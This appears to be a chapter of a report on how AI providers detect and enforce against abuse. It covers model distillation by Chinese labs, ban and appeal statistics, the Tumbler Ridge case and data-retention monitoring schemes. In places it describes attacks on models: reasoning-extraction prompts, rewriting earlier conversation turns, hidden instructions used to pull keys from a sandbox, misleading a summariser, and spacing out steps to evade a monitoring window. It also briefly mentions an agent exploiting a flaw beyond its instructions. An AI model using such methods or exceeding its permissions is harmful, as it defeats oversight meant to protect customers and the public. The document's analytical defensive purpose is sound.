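The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek's July traffic came to about 860,000 exchanges a day, roughly half of Alibaba's average of 1.6 million. Some of the increase since February may also come from better detection.

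The number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba rose within a few months. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes a letter of 10 June in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, through almost 25,000 accounts. If that count was complete, Alibaba must have collected at least 122 million more by the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. Either the extraction sped up or Anthropic later linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

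The account figures are harder to reconcile. In September Anthropic described a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, a second pool of unstated size, and a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. These may be counts of different things, but Anthropic doesn't explain how they fit with the 25,000.

### Why one account looks normal

Even at Alibaba's peak, each account sent only about 860 exchanges a day, which a busy coding tool could also do. Moonshot's accounts sent far fewer. Anthropic found that Moonshot had been secretly forwarding some of its own customers' requests to Claude and showing them Claude's answers. Over ten days, it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. Many came from real people with ordinary questions, so neither the amount nor the content of one account's traffic would have looked strange.

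The requests that labs write for training can look just as innocent. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Many office workers write similar prompts. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts that seem to be working together.

Banning one account has almost no effect on a network of fake accounts. Anthropic found a single reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. If the company banned 200 of them a day and the operator opened 200 more, the network would stay the same size. The operator could also compare the banned accounts with the remaining ones and learn how the company had detected them.

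### Linking accounts

Anthropic's systems link accounts by what they have in common. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which suggested that software was spreading one job across them.

Alibaba's first pool used residential proxies (which route traffic through home internet connections), disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. Each clue is weak evidence of fraud, but together they are stronger. Suppose that one account in 1,000 is fraudulent and that the clues are independent. All the percentages here are invented.

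| Clue | Fraudulent accounts that have it | Honest accounts that have it | Chance of fraud with this clue and those above it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residential proxy | 60% | 1% | 5.7% |
| Disposable email | 50% | 2% | 60% |
| Virtual card | 70% | 5% | 95% |

The 95% figure assumes that the three signals are independent, which is probably wrong, because a person who cares about privacy may well use all three. If half of the honest people with a residential proxy also used a disposable email, and half of those used a virtual card, the chance of fraud would fall to about 8%, and about 11 of every 12 automatic bans would hit honest users.

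Classifiers add evidence from the requests themselves. Anthropic has built several to detect attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Alibaba made its attempts easier to detect by adding the same instruction to each request, telling Claude to write its reasoning between tags. Others were more careful. One lab tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then used the few that worked in a larger attack.

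Safeguards against hacking can also lead a lab to copy other models instead. Zhipu first tried to copy Fable 5's hacking abilities, gave up because the model's cyber safeguards were spoiling the results, and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu's employees chose these models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Fable 5's safeguards succeeded, but much of the problem moved to the other company.

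### Naming the organisation before banning it

Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to a specific organisation instead of banning them individually. Once it knows that 3,000 accounts serve one customer, it can close them together, including those whose own activity has not yet looked suspicious.

Software can group the accounts, but identifying who runs them usually requires other evidence. In Moonshot's case, request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, the timing of the traffic fitted the company's public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Thousands of unrelated accounts would not normally switch together that quickly, although a single hobbyist might.

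Some clues lie outside the API traffic. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax. The reseller offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic does not explain how it found the connection, but a person can notice this kind of oddity by reading a company's website and wondering how it makes money.

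Human investigators are also needed because resellers send different customers' requests through the same accounts. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Software that treated every linked account as Alibaba's would wrongly attribute its rivals' traffic to it, and perhaps also traffic from students who only wanted help with their code.

The method also takes time, and at Alibaba's peak, each extra week of investigation would have let through about 20 million more exchanges. Even a large ban can fail. When Anthropic closed the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Banning both pools at once would have been more disruptive, but Anthropic would have had to know about the second one first.

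For that reason, Anthropic has also made the stolen material less useful. Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds, and with Fable 5.1 the company stopped new API accounts from changing earlier parts of a conversation to make the model reveal that reasoning. These measures work without anyone identifying the account, but they may annoy developers who edit long conversations for legitimate reasons.

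### What the accused have answered

The companies have mostly been quiet. Babu reports in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters in February. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June either, and had still not publicly addressed the allegations when People Matters covered the dispute in July.

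After American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the full statement in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026).

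On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly accused six Chinese companies of systematic distillation and judged that Beijing was "likely" aware of it, Caixin Global reported in *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). China called the claims unfounded and promised to retaliate against any measures based on them, MLex reported in *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026).

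The agencies' list includes five of the seven companies Anthropic named, leaves out Xiaomi and SenseTime, and adds StepFun. The overlap supports Anthropic's account, though the agencies may have relied partly on information from the same American AI companies.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it is accusing its competitors and uses the cases to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. There is some evidence, contrary to the ministry's claim, but the best of it is metadata that only Anthropic holds, so outsiders have to take much of the attribution on trust.

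### The cost to honest customers

A company whose key is stolen may face a bill, a warning about abuse it knew nothing about, or the loss of its service. Under Microsoft's standard agreement, customers are responsible for any use by their end users that breaks the terms. A thief is not an end user in the normal sense, but the company may first have to convince Microsoft that the key was stolen. Cancelling the key does much less harm than suspending the account, although any product that depends on the key will stop working until someone replaces it.

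Users of fake accounts can be innocent too. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers did not know their questions were going to Claude. Anthropic's investigators found an engineer's working passwords for systems at several large Chinese companies, along with surveillance footage of a person whom a probable military user was tracking. Neither the engineer nor the person in the footage had chosen to share anything with Anthropic.

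When Anthropic's systems detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, they can require the user to prove their identity. Users who fail lose their accounts. As with the vetting of individual security professionals, the user needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects scans, digital IDs and temporary paper documents, according to a copy of its instructions in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026). An outside company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them, for example when reviewing an appeal.

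The check usually takes less than five minutes, and users get several attempts. For an account with an 8% chance of being fraudulent, as in the earlier example, the check is far better than a ban. But 92 of every 100 people asked would be honest, and some of them will have no suitable document or will not want to show their face to a company they have never heard of. Users who pass may still be banned, because the instructions list "account creation from an unsupported location" among the reasons for a ban after the check.

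Determined criminals can defeat identity checks. The group that attacked the AI vendor's sandbox also mass-produced verified accounts on financial exchanges and marketplaces, using software that got through the identity checks. In another of its schemes, victims completed a real identity check on a lookalike website while the criminals captured the verified session. Anthropic does not report that this worked against its own checks, but identity checks mainly make fake accounts more expensive, and a large AI lab can afford to pay more than a student can.

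Innocent users can also come under suspicion because they share an IP address with an abuser. A residential proxy routes traffic through an ordinary household's connection, so a family can share an address with a reseller without knowing it. The same can happen to students on a university network or employees in the same office. A shared address should therefore count for little unless the accounts also share something rarer, such as a payment card.

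In July 2026 it emerged that Anthropic's Claude Code tool had been tracking markers that indicated which users were in China. Alibaba classified the tool as a security risk and banned its employees from using it from 10 July, according to TechRadar's *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic has a good reason to look for these users, since it doesn't offer Claude in China. But a location marker can't distinguish someone copying the model from a programmer using it for ordinary work. Neither of Anthropic's two distillation reports estimates how many honest users its measures have cut off.

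## Eleven million bans in six months: how review and investigation scale with usage

Anthropic's half-yearly figures on bans and appeals give at least a partial idea of how many honest users it cuts off. The company reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). That is about 63,000 a day, and nearly eight times the total for the previous six months.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
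| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, appeals rose about as fast as bans, but the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. YouTube saw a similar pattern in 2020, when it let software remove videos without human review. If appeals to Anthropic had kept succeeding at the late-2025 rate, the company would have restored about 13,000 accounts in early 2026 instead of 42,000.

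Anthropic publishes these figures without explaining the change. Its bans may have become less accurate as their number grew. Its appeals process may also have become more careful, or more willing to give people a second chance, in which case the higher success rate would be good news.

### What the ban figures include

The bans cover much more than hacking and weapons. Anthropic's February and August 2025 updates listed only breaches of its Usage Policy as grounds for a ban. By its January 2026 update, the company had added breaches of its terms of service and Supported Region Policy. A ban on a student who logs in from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude can therefore count the same as a ban on an extortionist. The stated grounds were the same for the last two periods, so the new wording doesn't explain the jump in bans between them.

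Fake accounts might explain many of the 11.4 million bans. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. If Anthropic had banned all of them every week and the operator had replaced them each time (an invented rate), the network would have added about 520,000 bans in six months. The number of people banned is probably well below 11.4 million.

The totals also combine chat subscriptions with API accounts, so they don't show how many API customers lost access. They leave out requests that a classifier blocked without a ban, which is what happened to most people who triggered Fable 5's filters.

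As with YouTube's removals, the number of wrong bans could fall within a wide range. The 42,000 overturned bans are 0.37% of the total. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million would have been mistakes. That is probably too high, because someone running 500 fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. But plenty of honest people don't appeal either. They open another account, switch to a competitor, or assume that nobody will read the form.

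Even the 42,000 is a slightly uncertain minimum, because some successful appeals may have come from abusers who gave convincing explanations, and Anthropic may have restored some accounts out of leniency.

### Sixty-six people or 1,900

Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes for each appeal or ban and works 1,000 hours in half a year. Suppose also that an investigation takes three people ten working days, a total of 240 hours, and that a company wants to complete 50 investigations. These figures are assumptions, since Anthropic hasn't published its own times.

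| Task in the first half of 2026 | Items | Time for each | People needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decide every appeal | 398,000 | 10 minutes | 66 |
| Review every ban | 11.4 million | 10 minutes | 1,900 |
| Check a random sample of bans | 1,000 | 10 minutes | One person for about a month |
| Investigate whole operations | 50 | 240 hours | 12 |

A company of Anthropic's size can afford a team of 66 people. The difficulty is how fast the team would have to grow, because the same calculation for late 2025 gives only nine people. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that each appeal takes ten minutes. At two minutes, which is hardly enough time to read a few conversations, Anthropic would need 13 people. At half an hour, it would need about 200.

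Reviewing every ban would take 1,900 people. This is possible, since Facebook once had about 15,000 reviewers, but it looks like poor value because most of the 1,900 might spend their time confirming that batches of obviously fake accounts were fake.

The random sample would provide much more information for the work involved. If reviewers found that 20 of the 1,000 bans were wrong, the true rate would probably be between 1.1% and 2.9%, or about 130,000 to 330,000 wrong bans. The top of that range is less than three times the bottom, compared with almost 30 times for the existing range, and the review would take about 167 hours. Reviewers would need to judge the cases without simply trusting the original flag, and some records would contain too little information to judge. A second sample of only API customers would be useful because their bans do the most damage and are probably too few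 to show up in the first.

An investigation takes as much staff time as 1,440 appeals, and OpenAI had published only about two cases a month by late 2025, so 50 in half a year is ambitious. But one investigation can close many accounts together. If 240 hours of work had been enough to identify Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the work would have taken about three minutes per account, less than the ten a reviewer spends on an appeal, and the investigator would also know who was behind the accounts.

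Growth in usage affects appeal reviews and investigations differently. Eight times as many bans brought almost eight times as many appeals, each from a person waiting for an answer. Investigations don't have to increase at the same rate. If leads grow eightfold and the team stays the same size, investigators drop a larger share of the leads, and no published figure changes.

Anthropic's child safety figures show that matching known images is the easiest kind of enforcement to expand. In the first half of 2026, the company sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for child abuse reports. It reported 421 pieces of content in the second half of 2024, though the two counts may use different units. Of the 2026 reports, 12,614 came from hash matching, in which software compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with fingerprints of known abuse images. A new classifier for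 unknown images accounted for another 2,018. Only 193 concerned grooming, trafficking, imminent danger to a child or similar situations, where someone usually has to understand what a person is doing.

### When a whole company loses access

A ban can also hit an entire business at once. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a poster called alpinisme says that about 70 people at their agricultural technology company found their Claude accounts suspended one Monday morning. Each had received an email with a link to an appeal form, so the poster first assumed the ban was personal and wondered which recent request had caused it. Colleagues then worked out on Slack that it covered the whole company. A day and a half later, they were still waiting for an answer.

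The poster is anonymous, and neither Anthropic's side nor the outcome is known. The ban may have been a mistake, or one employee may have done something seriously wrong. The poster's guesses about the cause included conversations about fertiliser and GPS satellites, which would be normal subjects for such a company but could trigger a classifier meant to detect work on explosives or guided weapons.

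The company's API keys kept working even though its administrators had lost their logins. They could no longer see what the API was being used for or what it cost, but they still received a renewal bill. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a blog post about such suspensions, discusses whether access, administration, appeals and billing stay aligned when a provider suspends a customer. In this case they apparently did not. Leaving the API running may have spared the company's own customers, but it would have been a strange choice if Anthropic believed the company was dangerous. Without their logins, the administrators also couldn't check whether a key had been stolen, which was one of the things they should have been checking at the time.

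Cases like this complicate the appeal figures too. If all 70 employees filled in the form and Anthropic counts each one, one mistaken decision would produce 70 appeals and 70 overturned bans. About 600 such mistakes would account for all 42,000.

A provider could avoid some of this harm by having a person review the account before suspending any organisation with more than, say, 20 users. Even at two hours each, 1,000 such reviews in half a year would take only two people. The drawback is that a reseller posing as a company with 70 employees would also keep its access until someone reviewed the account.

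### How many people do the work

AI companies rarely disclose how many people review or investigate abuse. Anthropic's overview for EU regulators describes its classifiers in some detail but gives no staffing numbers. In a blog post quoted by CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026), OpenAI described the people who review conversations about harming others as "a small team".

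More than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the small team covering them had 20 reviewers, each spending 40 hours a week on ten-minute cases, it could handle 4,800 cases a week, or about one for every 190,000 users. The classifier would have to be set to flag no more cases than that. In practice, the number of reviewers limits how sensitive a classifier can be, whatever threshold the engineers think is right.

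*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes a much larger group, but those contractors were evaluating the model's answers, not looking for abuse. Their number is therefore little guide to the size of the safety teams, though it does suggest that OpenAI can find readers when it wants them and that a small abuse team is partly a matter of priorities.

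### Using AI to stretch investigators

Investigators can review more material if a model reads it first. Anthropic's staff used Claude extensively in their ten-day investigation of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. The summarising system that Sumers and colleagues built for computer use also has a model do the first reading.

Suppose an account has 300 exchanges and a person needs two minutes to read each one. Reading them all would take ten hours. Spending ten minutes on a summary report and then checking 20 of the original exchanges would take 50 minutes, one-twelfth of the time. These times are invented, but the time saved explains why companies like the method.

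The model's mistakes can also mislead whoever reads the summaries. Anthropic staff had found 96% of the single summaries accurate enough to judge harm, so about 12 in 300 would not be. A few bad summaries hardly matter if the account sent phishing emails every day, because the rest would still show the pattern. They matter much more when the evidence is one small change, as when the developer of the targeting software switched its default scenario to Taiwan. An attacker might also write text to mislead the summariser. GTG-50020 had already used hidden instructions to extract keys from an AI vendor's sandbox.

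Anthropic's Clio, a system the company described in December 2024, starts from conversations instead of accounts. A model summarizes what each conversation is about, software groups similar conversations together, and the model then describes each group without names or other private details. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can move from broad topics to narrow ones. In one case Clio exposed a network of automated accounts using similar prompts to write spam for search engines, even though no single conversation had broken the rules.

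Account-by-account reports miss this kind of link. But Clio is better at finding 400 accounts doing the same odd thing than one account doing something unique, because it protects privacy partly by discarding groups with too few users or conversations. A lone spy with an unusual project would probably be in one of those groups.

OpenAI has also claimed that its tools make investigations much faster. In May 2024 it wrote that the influence operations in its first report had taken days to investigate instead of weeks or months, and that October it said the tools had cut some analytical steps from days to minutes. It published no comparison with investigators working without the tools. Speeding up one step also doesn't shorten the others. If reading logs takes eight days of a ten-day investigation and a model cuts that to an hour, the other two days remain, for jobs such as checking outside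 evidence, warning victims and deciding whom to name. The investigation becomes about five times faster, and the 12 people in the earlier table could complete roughly 250 cases instead of 50, still very few compared with 11.4 million bans.

AI could handle appeals as well. If a model decided the easiest 80% of the 398,000 appeals and was right 98% of the time, 13 people could deal with the rest. The model would also make about 6,400 wrong decisions, which would be final unless users could ask for a person. The larger worry is that it could repeat the classifiers' mistakes. Anthropic's classifiers are prompted or fine-tuned Claude models. If one mistakes an agricultural company's fertiliser questions for bomb-making, a second Claude model may well make the same mistake. A provider that automates appeals should at least have people recheck a random sample of the rejections.

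### Tumbler Ridge: a warning that people read

More reviewers would not have helped in the worst known failure, because several people had already read the warning. The case involved ChatGPT rather than the API, but it is the best-documented example of a company's staff disagreeing about a flag.

In June 2025 Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), an automated system flagged the posts and about a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do. Some thought the posts could indicate real violence and urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, and the company banned the account.

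On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five students at her former school before killing herself.

OpenAI's rule at the time was to contact the police only about a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in what they could see. OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause a family.

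The victims' lawyers describe the decision differently. In complaints reported in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), they allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). They also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, the investigators judged the threat correctly, and the failure lay in who had the authority to act on their judgement.

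The ban also failed to keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. She had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. The company already had a system meant to recognise banned users who came back, but it did not detect her. As far as anyone has reported, she got around the ban without the proxies and virtual cards that a reseller network uses.

### When to call the police

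OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year to the police, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, which summarises another Wall Street Journal article. Some staff reportedly wanted to refer more, while the legal team argued for users' privacy. OpenAI has 900 million weekly users, so 30 referrals a year is one for every 30 million of them.

Rare violence creates the same base-rate problem as rare hacking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI bans 20,000 accounts a year for violent conversations and ten of those users will go on to attack someone. Reporting all of them would send the police to 1,999 people who were not going to attack anyone for each one who was. But if reviewers could rank the cases well enough to put five of the ten in the top 500, and OpenAI reported only those 500, one report in 100 would concern a future attacker.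 Many police forces would probably want those reports, provided they knew how weak each one was.

The police can also check things that OpenAI can't. Officers had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. Chats that looked ambiguous to an employee in California might have looked much worse to an officer who knew that. But the police already knew about her and might have done nothing new. British Columbia claims in its lawsuit against OpenAI that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That is a fair claim, but nobody can show that a call would have prevented it.

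An API provider would often have less information to give the police. If Van Rootselaar had used another company's chatbot that ran on OpenAI's API, OpenAI might have had only a scrambled identifier and needed that company's help to provide a name.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI loosened its criteria for contacting the police, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that, under the new rules, the company would report the June 2025 account if it were discovered today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which the automated systems flag violence.

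In her letter, written 16 days after the shooting, she dates the work with outside experts to "several months ago", so some of the loosening may have come before the attack. If it did, rereading that year's difficult cases under the new criteria might have led the company to refer this one to the police in time. Rereading 2,000 old cases at half an hour each would take one person half a year, and a company could start with the cases its staff had argued about.

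*Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which OpenAI had published by April, describes its process more fully. Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained reviewers read it in context, along with the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on. Staff then investigate a limited number of cases more deeply, assessing the risk against structured criteria. The sequence is sensible, but it resembles what happened in June 2025, when the flag also reached people who took it seriously. The looser criteria are the more important change. In this description, OpenAI doesn't say who makes the final decision when investigators and executives disagree.

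Chief executive Sam Altman apologised to the town in a letter that April. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). Eby wanted one national standard for when AI companies must report a user. This would take the decision away from a company's public relations staff, but companies facing penalties for failing to report would probably report far more people than the police could visit.

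British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, seeking its costs and a court order to change how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, thought OpenAI had taken no meaningful steps to address the concerns of survivors and families. OpenAI replied that it remained committed to working with governments and the police.

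In February, the province's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI about its policies and its applications' interactions with Van Rootselaar. The commissioner opened an investigation in June when the company did not comply, and in September ordered it to produce the information. OpenAI went to court in October to challenge the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). Without seeing the conversations and the rules staff were working under, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's leaders dismissed a clear threat or correctly applied a rule that was too strict.

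## Data retention and customer-run review: who may look at the evidence

British Columbia's privacy commissioner can order OpenAI to hand over the records it has kept, but under zero data retention (ZDR), even the provider's own investigators have no records to read. AI companies and their biggest customers argued about ZDR for much of 2026, as the strongest models became so good at hacking that the lack of records mattered.

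### What an investigator loses

Under ZDR, a classifier can still check each request as it passes through, but it can't compare the request with an earlier one that the provider has deleted. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes an example in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might ask either question, but to someone who can see both, they look more like preparation for a break-in.

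Stored text also lets investigators examine what happened before an abuser was detected. When an alarm led Anthropic to the GTG-1002 espionage group, the attacks had been going on for up to two weeks, and investigators could review the earlier traffic. If Anthropic had deleted each exchange straight away, it could have blocked the group's next request but would have struggled to warn the organisations already under attack.

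Under zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and it keeps the text itself where it needs to in order to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that people can review them. A provider can therefore see, for example, that a customer triggered 300 hacking flags in one day, but it usually can't read the requests that triggered them.

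### Why customers want nothing kept

A bank advising on an unannounced merger has to control who knows about it, and a reviewer at an AI company would be one more person who knows. Many of the regulated businesses Anthropic consulted described rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug safety reports. Adding another company that stores such data can also require a business to notify every client and rewrite contracts.

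Stored text can end up in court too. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, the court made the company keep chat logs that were due for deletion, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said this did not affect ZDR customers because it never had their data, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

Lawyers were worried about human review well before the 2026 dispute. eDiscovery Today's *Microsoft Employees Might Review* (2024) warned them that Microsoft stored Azure prompts for up to 30 days and that its employees could read flagged ones. Only "managed" customers, roughly those with their own Microsoft account team, could apply to opt out. A lawyer working alone could not apply, despite having the same duty of confidentiality as a big firm.

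### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its strongest models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* set a 30-day retention period for prompts and outputs on every platform, including when customers reached the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Older models kept their existing terms. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic was already storing their conversations.

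By default, Anthropic's employees can't read stored conversations. If an automated system flags something, a small set of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic automatically deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them, and it can keep flagged content for up to two years. These are good protections against employees snooping, but they don't help a law firm whose clients haven't agreed to let any outsider read their documents.

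Anthropic gave best-of-N jailbreaking as one reason for the rule. That reason seems fairly weak, since the hundreds of blocked attempts should already show up in the classifier results that Anthropic keeps under ZDR. Its other reason, espionage and extortion spread over many requests, is much stronger, because an attack split into harmless-looking pieces may produce hardly any flags.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic never argued for 30 days in particular. Keeping data for that long suits hacking cases reasonably well. GTG-1002's campaign and the investigation that followed took about three and a half weeks at most, and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks. It suits biology less well, because if nobody flags anything in the first month of a two-year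 virology project, that month's text is gone by the time the later work looks odd.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 under these terms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, would not run its verified tests because they would have exposed its private questions. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted internal use and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models. Anthropic puts it more mildly, saying that many customers "found it difficult".

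Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if rivals didn't adopt it too. OpenAI didn't, and on 19 August it promised to keep offering ZDR on its frontier models. Anthropic relaxed the rule on 1 September, after 12 weeks in its strict form. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that Anthropic makes most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It could therefore hardly ignore these customers.

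### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's replacement is called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). The customer stores its prompts and outputs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of recent traffic for signs of stolen credentials or attempts to develop hacking or biological weapons capabilities. When they find a worrying pattern, they alert the customer's security team, and no Anthropic employee reads the conversations.

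*Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic opened a public beta to eligible customers on 23 November. The alert is now called a Safety Case. The customer's team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so a customer can feed it into its usual security alert software without spreading confidential text around the company.

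The beta covers Anthropic's own platform and access through Amazon and Google. Support for Microsoft's cloud was still "coming soon" in late November. It is too early to say how many Safety Cases the system produces or how many of them involve real misuse.

The length of the rolling window is also unclear. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* predicted the same 30 days as before, while The Stack wrote that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. Help Net Security noted in September that Anthropic had not given a length. An attacker who knew the length could space out suspicious steps so that no two fell inside the same window.

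In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable models with plain ZDR for their own internal applications. For up to 12 weeks before the beta, some customers therefore had Anthropic's strongest public models without the new monitoring or the 30-day records, which Anthropic had called necessary in June. Its real-time classifiers still ran, and a large bank is unlikely to be a front for spies, so the extra risk was probably small. But a hacker with one of those banks' keys could also have used the models without the records or new monitoring.

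Privacy advocates can reasonably object that a promise to keep records from employees is narrower than a promise to keep them from the company's systems as well. Anthropic's software has to unlock and read the records to scan them, wherever they are. When the two companies announced their plans, neither had published an independent audit of its design or explained whether someone suing it could obtain logs held by its customers.

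### What OpenAI and Microsoft do instead

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP), which it previewed in August, also looks for patterns across related interactions in storage that the customer controls. The main difference is that OpenAI learns the category and severity of the suspected misuse, but doesn't see the text, and can use that information to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer gets the full alert and can send OpenAI the conversations if it wants to appeal.

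By November, OpenAI had two further arrangements for specific customers, and both require advance written notice. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores the text in encrypted form and does not let people access it unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which is for investigating or preventing severe risks, OpenAI can keep text that its classifiers flag and can have people read it.

By default, Microsoft may store flagged Azure prompts for human review. If the customer's Azure service is in the European Economic Area, the employees who read the prompts must be there too. Managed customers can apply for an exemption. If Microsoft approves it, software can still check their prompts as they arrive, but Microsoft stores nothing for people to review. Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" without human review.

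| Arrangement | Where the text stays | Who can read flagged text | What the provider's staff learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or its cloud partner | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The flagged text |
| Anthropic's EFS | Customer's cloud storage | Customer's staff | What the customer reports back |
| OpenAI's ZDR with PSP | Customer's storage | Customer's staff | Category and severity |
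| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI | OpenAI reviewers | The flagged text |
| Azure by default | Microsoft, in the customer's region | Authorised Microsoft employees | The flagged text |
| Azure with an exemption | Nowhere, for abuse monitoring | Nobody at Microsoft | The result of the automated check |

If the automated check finds severe or recurring abuse by an exempt customer, Microsoft may limit the customer's access. It may also ask the customer to turn human review back on to reduce the risk of further limits. Innocent customers have good reason to agree, and guilty customers who refuse risk losing the service.

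### When the customer is the victim

EFS is most useful when a key is stolen, because the customer knows which requests are its own. Suppose the monitor detects someone using a bank's key to scan a hospital's network. An Anthropic reviewer would not know whether the bank had hired security testers. The bank's security team can quickly find out and, if it had not, cancel the key.

The customer is also best placed to investigate a rogue employee. It can check what the person was supposed to be working on and which other systems they opened that week, neither of which an AI company can see. Large companies already monitor staff for this kind of misconduct. EFS can also catch an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions, for example by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database, and the customer is best placed to say what those instructions were.

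However, if the rogue employee works in the security team, the Safety Case may go to their own queue. An intruder who has taken over the company's whole cloud account, not just an API key, might be able to delete the records. A sensible customer would send alerts to more than one department and keep the logs where its ordinary administrators can't change them.

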